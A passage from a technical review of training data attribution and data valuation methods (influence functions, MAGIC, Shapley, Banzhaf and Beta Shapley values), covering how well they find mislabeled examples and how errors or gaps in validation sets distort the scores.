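Predictions can also be wrong because of random variation between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, argues that traditional methods don't properly account for this variation. Removing one example may change the loss by less than a new random starting point does.

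Different methods can also rank training examples differently for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal features, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings from different families of methods agreed little. Even within the gradient family, the rank correlation between dot products and a Hessian-based score was negligible.

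The same two kinds of gradient score did much better on a second test, which used one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this as agreement on relative importance. But their test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each test case, so two exactly reversed rankings would count as perfect agreement. The two methods may therefore give high importance to the same documents but, in some cases, differ on which ones help and which hurt.

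### Calculating influence through the whole training run

Researchers can get more accurate estimates by following every training step. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters and the data order, so that the trained model depends only on each example's weight. It then applies the chain rule backward from the test loss to the first training step. At each step, it reloads the model's saved state, adds up the direct effect of each example's weight, and carries the rest of the calculation back to the previous step. The result includes the effects of early steps on later ones.

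The predictions were tested by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same starting point and data order, many times with different subsets. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma 2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The older methods estimate an average effect over many training runs, so predicting the result of one particular run is especially hard for them.

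In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with other models. MAGIC's correlation was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories. When they removed 5% of the data, the correlation fell to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 0.99 for the language model.

These results are consistent with the finding that influence fades, because Schioppa and colleagues calculated scores at one point and training then moved away from it, whereas MAGIC follows the path that training actually took. MAGIC requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard training methods don't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps before the analysis begins can fix this, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data in those steps.

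The other limitation is the amount of computation required. Each test example needs its own backward calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward calculations by measuring weighted combinations of test examples. With 50 backward calculations for 500 test examples, their best method reached correlations of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for the language model. These were higher than the alternatives achieved with the same amount of computation, but far lower than those from the full calculation.

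A search for harmful training examples may not need all those separate calculations. If the target is the average loss on a validation set, one backward calculation gives the influence of every training example on it, because that average is a single combination of test examples. However, the correlations above come from removing random subsets, while data cleaning removes the examples with the most extreme scores. Neither set of experiments measured how accurate the predictions are for those examples or how many of them have wrong labels.

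## Shapley values and averages over many training sets

Influence functions estimate an example's effect in the full training set. The Shapley value averages the example's effect over training sets of every size, so it can also give credit to redundant examples.

### How the Shapley value divides credit

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint reward among the players of a cooperative game. Ghorbani and Zou apply it to data by treating the training examples as players and the model's performance as the reward.

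For a training set of *n* examples, let Δₖ(i) be the average change in performance, V, from adding example *i* to a set of *k* other examples, over all such sets. The Shapley value is

φ_i = [Δ₀(i) + Δ₁(i) + … + Δₙ₋₁(i)] / n.

The last term is the leave-one-out value, so it has only one *n*th of the weight. Four axioms justify the formula:

- **Null player:** an example that never changes performance, whichever set it joins, has a value of zero.
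- **Symmetry:** two examples with the same effect on every set have the same value.
- **Linearity:** if performance is a sum of two measures, an example's value is the sum of its values under each.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all examples add up to the performance of the full model minus that of a model trained on nothing.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. The three conditions other than efficiency allow a family of scores, called semivalues, as Kwon and Zou explain in *Beta Shapley* (2022). Each semivalue is a weighted average of the terms Δ₀ to Δₙ₋₁, and leave-one-out puts all the weight on the last term. Ghorbani and Zou stated incorrectly that these three conditions determine the Shapley formula up to a constant.

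### Two duplicates, a rare photo and an error

Suppose a training set has four photos. Two of them, a1 and a2, are nearly identical tabbies labeled "cat". The third, r, is a hairless dog labeled "dog", and the fourth, m, is a tabby mislabeled "dog". The validation set is 80% tabbies and 20% hairless dogs.

The model classifies tabbies by a majority vote of the tabbies it trained on. It gets them all right if the correct ones outnumber m, half of them right if there is a tie, and none right otherwise. It gets all the hairless dogs right if it trained on r, and half of them if it didn't. Its accuracy is therefore

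V = 0.8 × (1, 0.5 or 0) + 0.2 × (1 or 0.5).

Accuracy is 0.5 with no training data and 1.0 with all four photos. The table shows the average change in accuracy from adding each photo. Photo a2 has the same figures as a1.

| Other photos already in the set | Adding a1 | Adding r | Adding m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.400 | +0.100 | −0.400 |
| 1 | +0.267 | +0.100 | −0.400 |
| 2 | +0.267 | +0.100 | −0.267 |
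| 3 (leave-one-out) | +0.400 | +0.100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.333 | 0.100 | −0.267 |

Leave-one-out does not detect the error. The two correct tabbies outvote m, so removing m changes nothing, and m gets the same score as a redundant photo. The Shapley value of m is negative because m does harm in the smaller training sets, which have fewer correct tabbies to outvote it.

The error also changes the values of the correct photos. Without m, either tabby would be enough, so each would have a leave-one-out value of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.2. With m in the set, those values rise to 0.4 and 0.333 respectively, because removing one tabby now leaves a tie. The full model's accuracy is 1.0 with or without m, so under the efficiency axiom the Shapley values always add up to 0.5, and the other photos have to gain the 0.267 that m loses. Both tabbies are needed as long as m stays in the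 set with the wrong label, but one becomes redundant again once somebody corrects m's label.

Suppose we can keep only two photos. The two with the highest Shapley values are a1 and a2, which give an accuracy of 0.9. Keeping a1 and r would give 1.0. Ranking by value fails here because a1 and a2 are duplicates, and it counts their shared contribution twice. Adding their values to the starting accuracy of 0.5 gives 1.17, which is impossible. The symmetry axiom gives duplicates equal values, which seems fair if two people contributed them, but it also puts them next to each other in the ranking.

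### Estimating values from random orderings

The four photos form only 16 possible training sets, but 1,000 photos form more than 10³⁰⁰. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retraining the model after each addition.
3. Credit each example with the change in performance when it joins.
4. Repeat with new orderings and average each example's credits.

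In the order m, a1, r, a2, the credits are −0.4, +0.4, +0.1 and +0.4. Averaging each example's credits over all 24 orderings gives its exact Shapley value. Each example appears in every position equally often, so every set size counts equally. With randomly sampled orderings, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number sampled.

To save computation, Ghorbani and Zou stop partway through an ordering once performance is close to the full model's, and give the remaining examples zero credit. This works if later additions change little, but it can hide errors. In the order a1, r, m, a2, accuracy reaches 1.0 after two photos, so the shortcut gives m zero credit instead of −0.4. Averaged over all orderings, it would change m's value from −0.267 to −0.2. The problem should be smaller in a large training set, where one wrong label rarely has so much effect.

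Even with this shortcut, the method requires a lot of retraining. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, found that it could handle about 1,000 examples with simple models such as logistic regression, but took too long on larger datasets or deep networks. They recommend instead computing the values for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a photo according to the K training photos most similar to it. They measure similarity with features from a network trained on other data.

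For this classifier, an exact calculation needs no retraining. It sorts the training photos by their similarity to a validation photo and works from the farthest to the nearest. Let tᵢ be 1 if the *i*th nearest photo has the same label as the validation photo, and 0 otherwise. The farthest photo has the value tₙ/n, and each of the others has

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁)/K × min(K, i)/i.

Suppose K is 1, the validation photo is a tabby labeled "cat", and the training photos from nearest to farthest are m, a1, a2 and r. The formula gives r a value of 0, the correctly labeled tabbies a1 and a2 0.333 each, and m −0.667. The four values add up to zero, as they should, because the classifier gives the validation photo m's label, which is wrong.

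Leave-one-out values for the same classifier are zero for every photo outside the nearest K. Jia and colleagues proved that these values can predict which of two examples would help a random new training set more only if both are among the nearest K, whereas Shapley values can do so for any pair with different values. In their experiments, the nearest-neighbor Shapley values were about as useful as sampled ones and often took orders of magnitude less time to compute. However, they are computed for a substitute model, which may not make the same mistakes as the network we want to improve.

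### Giving set sizes different weights

The Shapley value gives every training set size equal weight, and Kwon and Zou question whether it should. They changed 10% of the labels in training sets of 200 examples and measured how much each example added to sets of different sizes. In small sets, mislabeled examples added clearly less than correct ones. In sets of more than about 150 examples, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

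Kwon and Zou's alternative, Beta Shapley, has two parameters that control how much weight each training-set size gets. Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value, Beta(16,1) strongly favors small sets, and Beta(1,16) favors large ones and is closer to leave-one-out. Choosing the weights this way means giving up the efficiency axiom, which fixes what the values add up to. Kwon and Zou argue that this total doesn't matter in a search for bad data, which needs only a ranking.

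The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every set rather than to every set size. Most sets are medium-sized, so these dominate the average. With 1,000 examples, more than 99% of all sets contain between 450 and 550 of them.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, chose this weighting because training is random. They computed Shapley values for 20 CIFAR-10 photos, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in training randomness. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out. The mislabeled photos' scores overlapped heavily with those of the correctly labeled ones.

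They measure a score's resistance to such noise by its safety margin, the largest disturbance to the performance measurements that can never reverse the order of two examples with clearly different scores. The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. It also takes less computation to estimate. An example's Banzhaf value equals the average performance of all models trained with it minus the average of all models trained without it, so each trained model helps estimate every example's value. Feldman and Zhang's method of estimating memorization has the same advantage.

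In the four-photo game, the choice of weights changes the values but not the two photos we would keep.

| Score | a1 and a2, each | r | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.333 | 0.100 | −0.267 |
| Banzhaf | 0.300 | 0.100 | −0.300 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.379 | 0.100 | −0.397 |

The weights matter more when somebody adds useless data. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, added randomly labeled points to one corner of a small artificial dataset, away from the test points. The added points had Banzhaf values of zero and didn't change those of the original points, but the total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than 25%. In a very small training set, even a distant point can be among the nearest neighbors, and the Shapley value weights such sets heavily. If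 a marketplace paid by Shapley value, a seller could earn money by adding useless data.

The same study copied every point in a dataset, which reduced all leave-one-out values to zero. Most of the previously nonzero Shapley and Banzhaf values remained informative.

When there are many contributors, the Shapley value becomes similar to an influence score. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied the value of one data source among *I* sources, where the others are random draws from a common population. They proved that it approaches

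(size of the source / average size) × c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I.

The number c measures how the source's data differ from the surrounding data, counting only differences that affect performance. It is zero for a source with the same mix of data as the rest. Rare data and wrong data both differ from the surroundings, so whether their values are positive or negative depends on how performance is measured. The last factor is about 0.05 for 100 sources and 0.001 for 10,000, so the values shrink as sources are added. Tamine and colleagues assume that performance depends smoothly on the proportions of different kinds of data, so their analysis leaves out any benefit from having more data.

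Small values are a particular problem for rare examples. If only one in 10,000 validation photos showed a hairless dog, r's Shapley value would be 0.00005, which random variation between training runs could easily hide.

### Detecting planted errors

Early work judged Shapley values largely by whether they could be used to find labels that researchers had deliberately made wrong. In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou ran this test on three datasets, each with a different model, inspecting examples from the lowest value to the highest. Ranking by Shapley value found the mislabeled examples with the fewest inspections. Ranking by leave-one-out value worked reasonably well for logistic regression but was close to random for the other two models.

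Kwon and Zou ran a larger comparison on 15 datasets with 10% of the labels changed. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that the method flags. Flagging every example would score 0.18. In a separate test, they trained on a quarter of each dataset, with higher-valued examples more likely to be selected.

| Score | F1 for finding wrong labels | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
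|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 56.4% |
| Nearest-neighbor Shapley | 0.409 | 73.5% |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 74.9% |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 75.7% |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 75.7% |
| Random selection | – | 72.2% |

Favoring small sets improved detection, and leave-one-out did no better than flagging everything. But an established detector based on model uncertainty, which doesn't estimate an example's value, reached 0.42, slightly above the ordinary Shapley value.

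Kwon and Zou also looked for real label errors among ten pairs of easily confused CIFAR-100 classes, such as maple and oak trees. Beta(16,1) was again the best of the valuation methods, but its average F1 score was only 0.225. Part of the drop may come from a lower error rate. An estimated 5.9% of the labels in the full test set are wrong, and F1 scores tend to be lower when errors are less common.

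*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 11 valuation methods. In a test with logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples, 5% to 20% of the labels were wrong. Shapley, Beta Shapley and nearest-neighbor Shapley were clearly better than random at finding the errors, but leave-one-out, influence functions and Banzhaf values were not. Wang and Jia, in contrast, found that Banzhaf values detected errors better than other semivalues did, but they used models with more randomness in training, where a large safety margin is more useful. With 1,000 training examples, Banzhaf values also depend mostly on sets of about 500, and Kwon and Zou's results suggest that a single wrong label has little measurable effect in sets that large.

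The best detector was Data-OOB, which trains many models on random samples of the data and compares each example's label with the predictions of models that didn't train on it. On one dataset with 20% wrong labels, its F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for nearest-neighbor Shapley and 0.29 for random scores. Data-OOB measures disagreement with a label, so it is closer to a difficulty score than to a measure of an example's effect. When Jiang and colleagues removed examples in order of their scores and retrained, Data-OOB did no better than random, while the Shapley methods did much better.

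A method that finds errors well may therefore not measure usefulness well. *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025), which used the same benchmark with 20% of labels changed, reports the opposite case. Its method, which estimates Shapley values by making a model unlearn data, was worse at finding wrong labels. But removing its lowest-valued examples hurt the model's performance less than removing the lowest-valued examples from most competing methods, and removing its highest-valued examples hurt performance more.

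Data without errors can also have low values. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the value of patient records from 22 British health centers for predicting colon cancer, and those from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the full population, but in Nottingham, patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than those who didn't. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this difference explains the negative value. The Nottingham records may be accurate and still make a model worse for the country as a whole.

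### Different games with the same values

Studies that used Shapley values to choose training data got inconsistent results, some much better than random selection and others no better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. A dataset of *n* examples contains 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty training sets, each with its own performance, and the Shapley calculation reduces these performances to *n* numbers. Very different patterns of performance across the training sets can therefore produce the same Shapley values.

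Their example has three contributors, such as hospitals, and a validation set drawn equally from three kinds of data. In one case, each contributor has a different kind. In the other, contributors 1 and 2 have the same two kinds, and contributor 3 has the remaining one.

| Training set | Accuracy, all different | Accuracy, 1 and 2 the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
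| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every contributor has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so we can't use the values to distinguish the cases. If we can choose only two contributors, any pair is equally good in the first case, but in the second we must include contributor 3.

Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of Shapley values and any two different training sets, one game with those values makes the first set better and another makes the second set better. Their Theorem 2 follows from this and applies to any rule that uses only the Shapley values to decide which of two sets is better. The rule's lowest success rate over games where the first set is better, plus its lowest success rate over games where the second is better, can't exceed 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves. The result also covers leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

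This is a worst-case result over all possible games, including ones that no real model would produce. It also assumes that the rule uses only the final values, although anyone who estimates them by retraining has already measured the performance of many training sets. So the theorem shows that Shapley values alone can't guarantee a good selection, but it doesn't imply that they usually fail.

Theorem 4 describes a case where Shapley values identify the best training set. Suppose that *k* examples are clean, the rest are bad, and adding a clean example to any set is at least as good as adding a bad one. Then the *k* examples with the highest Shapley values form the best training set of that size. The four-photo game meets this condition, with m as the only bad example, so the ranking correctly selects a1, a2 and r if we keep three photos. The theorem doesn't cover keeping two, where the ranking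 selects the duplicates.

Another theorem guarantees the best selection at every size if each example has a fixed weight and performance depends only on the sum of the weights, never falling as that sum grows. Duplicates violate this condition because adding a2 to an empty set helps more than adding r, but adding r helps more once a1 is in the set.

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas with logistic regression. For each dataset and selection size, they compared the examples with the highest Shapley values with 50,000 random sets. On clean data, the selected set performed slightly better or worse than the random average and far worse than the best random set. When many labels had been changed, the selected set matched or exceeded the best random set. They measured performance on the validation set they had used to compute the values, so the successes may look somewhat better than they would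 on new data.

Benchmarks with planted errors therefore make the method look better than it is. Randomly changing labels creates a group of examples that are worse than the clean ones in almost any training set, which is close to the condition in Theorem 4. These benchmarks test only whether the method can separate two groups of very different quality, not whether it can choose among correct examples, where redundancy matters.

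The condition is less plausible for natural data. The Nottingham records show that apparently correct data can do harm, while a wrong label surrounded by correct ones may do almost none. For some training sets, adding the bad example would then be better than adding the clean one. An F1 score also treats all false alarms alike, so it doesn't show whether the correct examples a method flags are redundant photos or the only photo of a hairless dog.

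### Separate values for each validation example

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that the values are useful but that ranking examples by a single total is the wrong way to use them. They agree that Shapley values fail on arbitrary games, but argue that machine learning produces games with more structure. Accuracy over a whole validation set is hard to summarize because different training examples help with different parts of it, while whether a model gets one validation photo right is much easier to summarize.

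Their method, NASH, has four steps:

1. Compute a separate Shapley value for each training example on each validation example.
2. For a candidate training set, add up its members' values on each validation example.
3. Convert each sum *x* into the score −exp(−λx), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and add up the scores. The constant λ controls how soon it levels off.
4. Build the training set one example at a time, always adding the one that raises the total score most.

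The first step requires no extra training, because measuring accuracy already checks every validation example. The third step prevents double counting. Once the chosen examples are probably enough to get a validation photo right, further help on that photo adds little to the score.

In the four-photo game, each correct tabby has a value of 0.417 on a validation tabby and 0 on a hairless dog, while r has a value of 0 on the tabby and 0.5 on the dog. NASH chooses a correct tabby first. With λ = 5, adding the second tabby would raise the average score over the validation photos by 0.09, and adding r would raise it by 0.18, so NASH chooses r and reaches an accuracy of 1.0. With λ = 1, the gains are 0.18 for the second tabby and 0.08 for r, so NASH chooses the tabby and makes the same mistake as the ordinary ranking. Tian and colleagues found that a wide range of λ worked well in their experiments.

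The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example has a consistent effect on any given validation example, meaning that adding it either never turns a right answer into a wrong one or never turns a wrong answer into a right one. A check on one dataset found violations in fewer than 0.2% of the sampled additions, even for the least consistent training example. Most additions probably change no prediction, which would help keep that rate low. Under this assumption, the model is provably likely to get a validation example right when the sum of the training examples' values on it exceeds some threshold. The thresholds are unknown, so NASH uses the smooth curve in step 3 to represent the chance that each sum has passed its threshold.

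They tested NASH with logistic regression on small tables of data and with two language models, BERT and Llama 2 7B, on tasks such as classifying movie reviews. In the main experiments, which had no added noise, NASH gave higher accuracy than random selection and the ordinary Shapley ranking, regardless of how many examples were selected. When they changed up to 30% of the labels, the ordinary ranking improved relative to random selection, as Wang and colleagues' results predict, but NASH remained better. NASH also improved selection with Banzhaf values. Semivalues that favor large sets still performed poorly.

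Tian and colleagues report accuracy on the same validation set that NASH uses to choose the examples, and a method that tracks every validation example separately has more opportunity to fit that set's peculiarities. The small experiments also had 2,000 validation examples for only 200 training examples, but someone with that many trusted examples would usually train on some of them.

Like the other methods here, NASH also depends on correct validation labels. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) found that noise compresses Shapley values toward zero. Even with perfect validation labels, NASH selects examples for their usefulness without checking whether they are correct. Tian and colleagues expect it to avoid mislabeled examples because these are likely to be harmful on every validation example. But a tabby mislabeled "dog" could push the model toward the right answer on hairless dogs.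 If nothing else in the chosen set helped with those photos, NASH could give the mislabeled tabby extra credit for the same reason it favors r.

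## How errors in the validation set change the scores

A signed score is only as reliable as the target used to calculate it, which is usually performance on a validation set, though for language models it can be a single query. *KAIROS* (2025) scores examples against validation data from a clean distribution. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) states the assumption behind many searches for wrong labels, which is that correctly labeled examples lower the loss on a clean validation set and mislabeled ones raise it. But the same people often label both the training and validation sets, so both may contain the same kinds of errors.

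The choice of performance measure can determine which label errors are found, even when every validation label is correct. In *Data Shapley Value for Handling Noisy Labels*, Enshaei, Rafiee and colleagues (2021) calculated Shapley values for 500 chest CT scans, 100 with signs of COVID-19 and 400 normal. In one experiment, they reversed 20% of the labels in each class. They measured performance by accuracy, by recall (the share of infected scans that the model recognizes) and by specificity (the share of normal scans that it recognizes). The table gives the share of each kind of error that was among the 100 lowest values.

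| Measure | Infected scans labeled normal | Normal scans labeled infected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 23% |
| Recall | 100% | 18% |
| Specificity | 0% | 96% |

Training on a scan labeled "normal" makes the model more likely to predict "normal", which tends to raise specificity even if the label is wrong. As a result, all 20 infected scans wrongly labeled "normal" looked useful when scored by specificity.

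### Random label errors

Suppose a task has two classes and somebody flips a random share *p* of the validation labels. A model with true accuracy *a* matches a recorded label either when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

measured accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = p + (1 − 2p)a.

Leave-one-out values are differences between two accuracies, so the constant *p* cancels and the factor (1 − 2p) remains. Shapley values are averages of such differences, so they shrink by the same factor. If *p* is 0.2, values keep 60% of their size. In the four-photo game, the two correct tabbies fall from 0.333 to 0.200, the hairless dog falls from 0.100 to 0.060, and the mislabeled tabby rises from −0.267 to −0.160. The signs and the order don't change. On average, every value is zero when *p* is 0.5, and the signs reverse when *p* is higher.

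Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the factor for *c* classes as 1 − *cp*/(*c* − 1). With ten classes and 20% of labels wrong (*p* = 0.2), it is 0.78.

These figures average over every possible set of errors, but a real validation set has only one. Suppose one training photo corrects the model's answers on ten validation photos, and another corrects eight others. If each validation label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the less useful photo scores higher about 25% of the time, and the two tie about 22% of the time. Training more models doesn't help, because every model is scored against the same wrong labels.

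The risk of confusing a useful training example with a harmful one is greatest when the example is rare and only one validation photo tests it. Its score has an 80% chance of keeping its full value and a 20% chance of having its sign reversed, so it shrinks to 60% only on average.

A larger validation set reduces this noise. For small differences between models, matching the precision of one clean label takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² noisy ones, which is 2.8 when *p* is 0.2 and 25 when *p* is 0.4. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) points out that the exact number depends on the labels' error rate and the model's true error, both unknown in practice. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, accuracy on small noisy validation sets correlated only weakly with accuracy on clean test data.

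Noisy validation labels are less of a problem for choosing between whole models than for scoring single training examples. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that with 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is a 99% chance that sampling error inflates the measured accuracy by no more than 4.8 percentage points. That may be precise enough to reject a bad model, but a single training example often changes accuracy by 0.1 points or less.

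Scores based on the loss behave differently from scores based on accuracy. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, studied a method that gives more weight to training examples whose gradients line up with the average validation gradient, as the simplest influence scores do. They proved that random label errors don't change the direction of the expected validation gradient if the loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for all possible labels add up to a constant. With two classes, the gradient shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2p. Absolute error is symmetric, but the usual loss, cross-entropy, is not.

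With the usual loss, a score's sign can change even when only 20% of the validation labels are wrong. A model that always gives the true class a probability of 98% has a high loss on the wrong labels, and its average validation loss would be lowest if that probability were 80%. A training example that makes the model more confident in correct answers would therefore look harmful. Ghosh and Lan found that absolute error worked significantly better under uniform noise, though the usual loss also did relatively well in their experiments.

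### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose that every hairless dog in the validation set for the four-photo game is mislabeled "cat". Hairless dogs make up 20% of that set, so the share of wrong labels is the same as in the random case above. But within this group *p* is 1, so the factor 1 − 2p is −1. The correctly labeled training photo of a hairless dog now has a value of −0.1, and one mislabeled "cat" that made the model give the opposite answer would have a value of +0.1. Removing the correctly labeled photo raises measured accuracy from 80% to 90%, while true accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

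If more than half of a group's validation labels are wrong, that group's contribution to the scores reverses, no matter how clean the rest of the set is. Adding validation data from the same source makes the scores more precise but doesn't correct this error.

To find biased labels, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* scores training examples by their effect on misclassified test cases. The same bias in the test labels would also undermine this search, because some of the model's mistakes would count as correct answers and be left out of the scoring.

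*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) shows a similar reversal among methods for collecting new data. Uncertainty sampling, which asks for labels on the examples a model is least sure about, looked like the fairest method when judged by the recorded labels but was actually the least fair.

Less extreme errors can also change the order of models. Toner and Storkey proved that only uniform random errors guarantee, for any data and any set of models, that the model with the highest measured accuracy is also the best one. They trained decision trees of different depths on data in which 42% of labels were wrong and the errors followed fixed pairs of classes. The depth with the highest measured accuracy was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best depth. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), a classifier with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored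 45.9% on noisy validation labels, below a classifier with a lower true accuracy.

Chen and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier still has the highest measured accuracy on a validation set with label errors, provided that the errors depend only on the true class and the correct label remains the most common one for each class. When Toner and Storkey used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training neural networks, the results matched those from clean labels, within the variation between runs, in 93% of settings. But these results concern a perfect model and successive stages of one training run, whereas Shapley values compare many imperfect models trained on different parts of the data. Neither result guarantees that Shapley values will rank training examples correctly.

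### Noise in the validation inputs

*Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* keeps the labels correct but adds random noise to the validation inputs, as somebody might do to protect private data. It uses a five-nearest-neighbor classifier, so a small change in a validation input can change which training examples are nearest to it and get the credit. On an artificial dataset with two classes and on credit card records, more noise lowered the average Shapley value, the spread of the values and the number of positive values.

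To explain this, the study tested validation examples individually and in pairs. It counted an example as near the decision boundary if the labels of its five nearest training neighbors were sufficiently mixed.

When the single validation example was near the boundary, noise pushed the training examples' values close to zero. When it was far from the boundary, the values kept their signs and their range shrank only a little. The number of positive values didn't change in either case.

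The number of training examples with positive values did fall when the researchers averaged over two validation examples from different classes. It fell by about 700 when both validation examples were far from the boundary. The drops were about 500 and 300 for the other two combinations, in which both or only one of the examples lay near the boundary. The researchers conclude that validation examples near the boundary mainly reduce the spread, while those far from it mainly reduce the number of positive values. If they list the last two figures in the same order as the combinations, the drop was smallest for the mixed pair, so distance from the boundary can't be the whole explanation.

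Noise in the validation inputs, unlike random label errors, can turn positive scores negative even on average. A rule that removes every example with a negative score would then discard more of the training data, even though that data hasn't changed.

The proposed correction rescales the scores from each group of validation examples and then shifts the total. On the artificial data and six real datasets, this brought the spread and the number of positive values close to their original levels. But the correction uses the clean scores to set both quantities, so the match doesn't show that individual examples regained their places in the ranking. Someone with only a noisy validation set doesn't have those clean scores.

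### Groups that the validation set misses

If the validation set in the four-photo game contained only tabbies, the hairless dog would have a Shapley value of exactly zero, because no validation photo would test what the model learns from it. In a real network its value could be negative, as in the earlier influence example.

Random sampling often leaves rare kinds of examples out of the validation set. If hairless dogs make up one in 10,000 photos, a validation set of 1,000 photos has only a 10% chance of containing one. A set of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 photos.

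*Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) describes the same gap in benchmarks for face analysis. Commercial systems performed far worse on a group that the benchmarks underrepresented, but this barely lowered their overall scores. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) adds that a model that relies on a misleading correlation in the training data will also do well on a validation set with the same correlation.

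Trying to clean a validation set automatically can make its coverage worse. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits a noisy training set in two and uses one part as the validation set. It fits a simple classifier to the other part and adjusts that part's labels until the classifier's predictions match the validation labels. The paper compares a random validation set, errors included, with three sets chosen to look clean. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 training labels that were correct after this adjustment.

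| Validation set | 50% noise, uniform | 80% noise, uniform | 40% noise, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with errors | 94.3% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Low loss | 92.0% | 74.4% | failed |
| Labels that match similar photos | 93.3% | failed | 82.7% |
| Confident clusters | 89.8% | 84.3% | 90.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the selected sets did worse because they didn't represent the clean data well, and plots of the photos' features support this. A filter that keeps low-loss photos would tend to remove unusual photos along with mislabeled ones. The comparison used artificial noise in which the correct label usually remained the most common, so it doesn't show that a random set is safe when annotators consistently mislabel a group.

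### What better validation data costs

The most direct remedy is a small set of carefully checked examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier defenses against deliberately corrupted training data assume between 100 and 10,000 verified images. The checking also has to be very accurate. The paper cites tests in which five such defenses failed when less than 1% of the verified set was corrupted. Ordinary mistakes should do less damage, since attackers design their examples to be harmful. In the paper's own experiments, the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number.

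When errors are random, labeling new examples can be better than rechecking old ones. Suppose we have 1,000 validation photos in two classes, 20% of the labels are wrong, and we can pay for 2,000 more labels from equally reliable annotators. If we get two more labels for each photo and take the majority vote, the error rate falls to about 10%, and the set is about as informative as 630 clean labels. If we label 2,000 new photos instead, the set is about as informative as 1,080 clean labels and covers more rare groups. Neither option fixes a mistake that all the annotators make, so correcting it requires someone who knows the right answer.

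Another option is to calculate scores on several validation sets. For Shapley values this takes no extra training, since the same models can be tested on every set, so most of the extra work is collecting and labeling the data. Random splits of one set show how much the scores depend on sampling noise, but only sets from different sources can expose an error that affects a whole source. *Eigen-Value* (2025) notes that values from one validation distribution don't carry over to a different one, and that existing methods that allow for such shifts take too much computation to be practical. When the scores differ between sets, somebody still has to decide which population matters. For example, the Nottingham patient records hurt a model for the whole of Britain but might help one for Nottingham.

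Separate scores for each class or group show such conflicts within a single validation set. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives each training example one influence score per class. An example may help every class, hurt every class, or help some at the expense of others. Only examples that hurt every class are clear candidates for removal. But, like Nguyen and colleagues' class averages, these scores may not distinguish the hairless dog from the mislabeled tabby. They also can't show that a photo helps with one breed if that breed is a small part of the class "dog".

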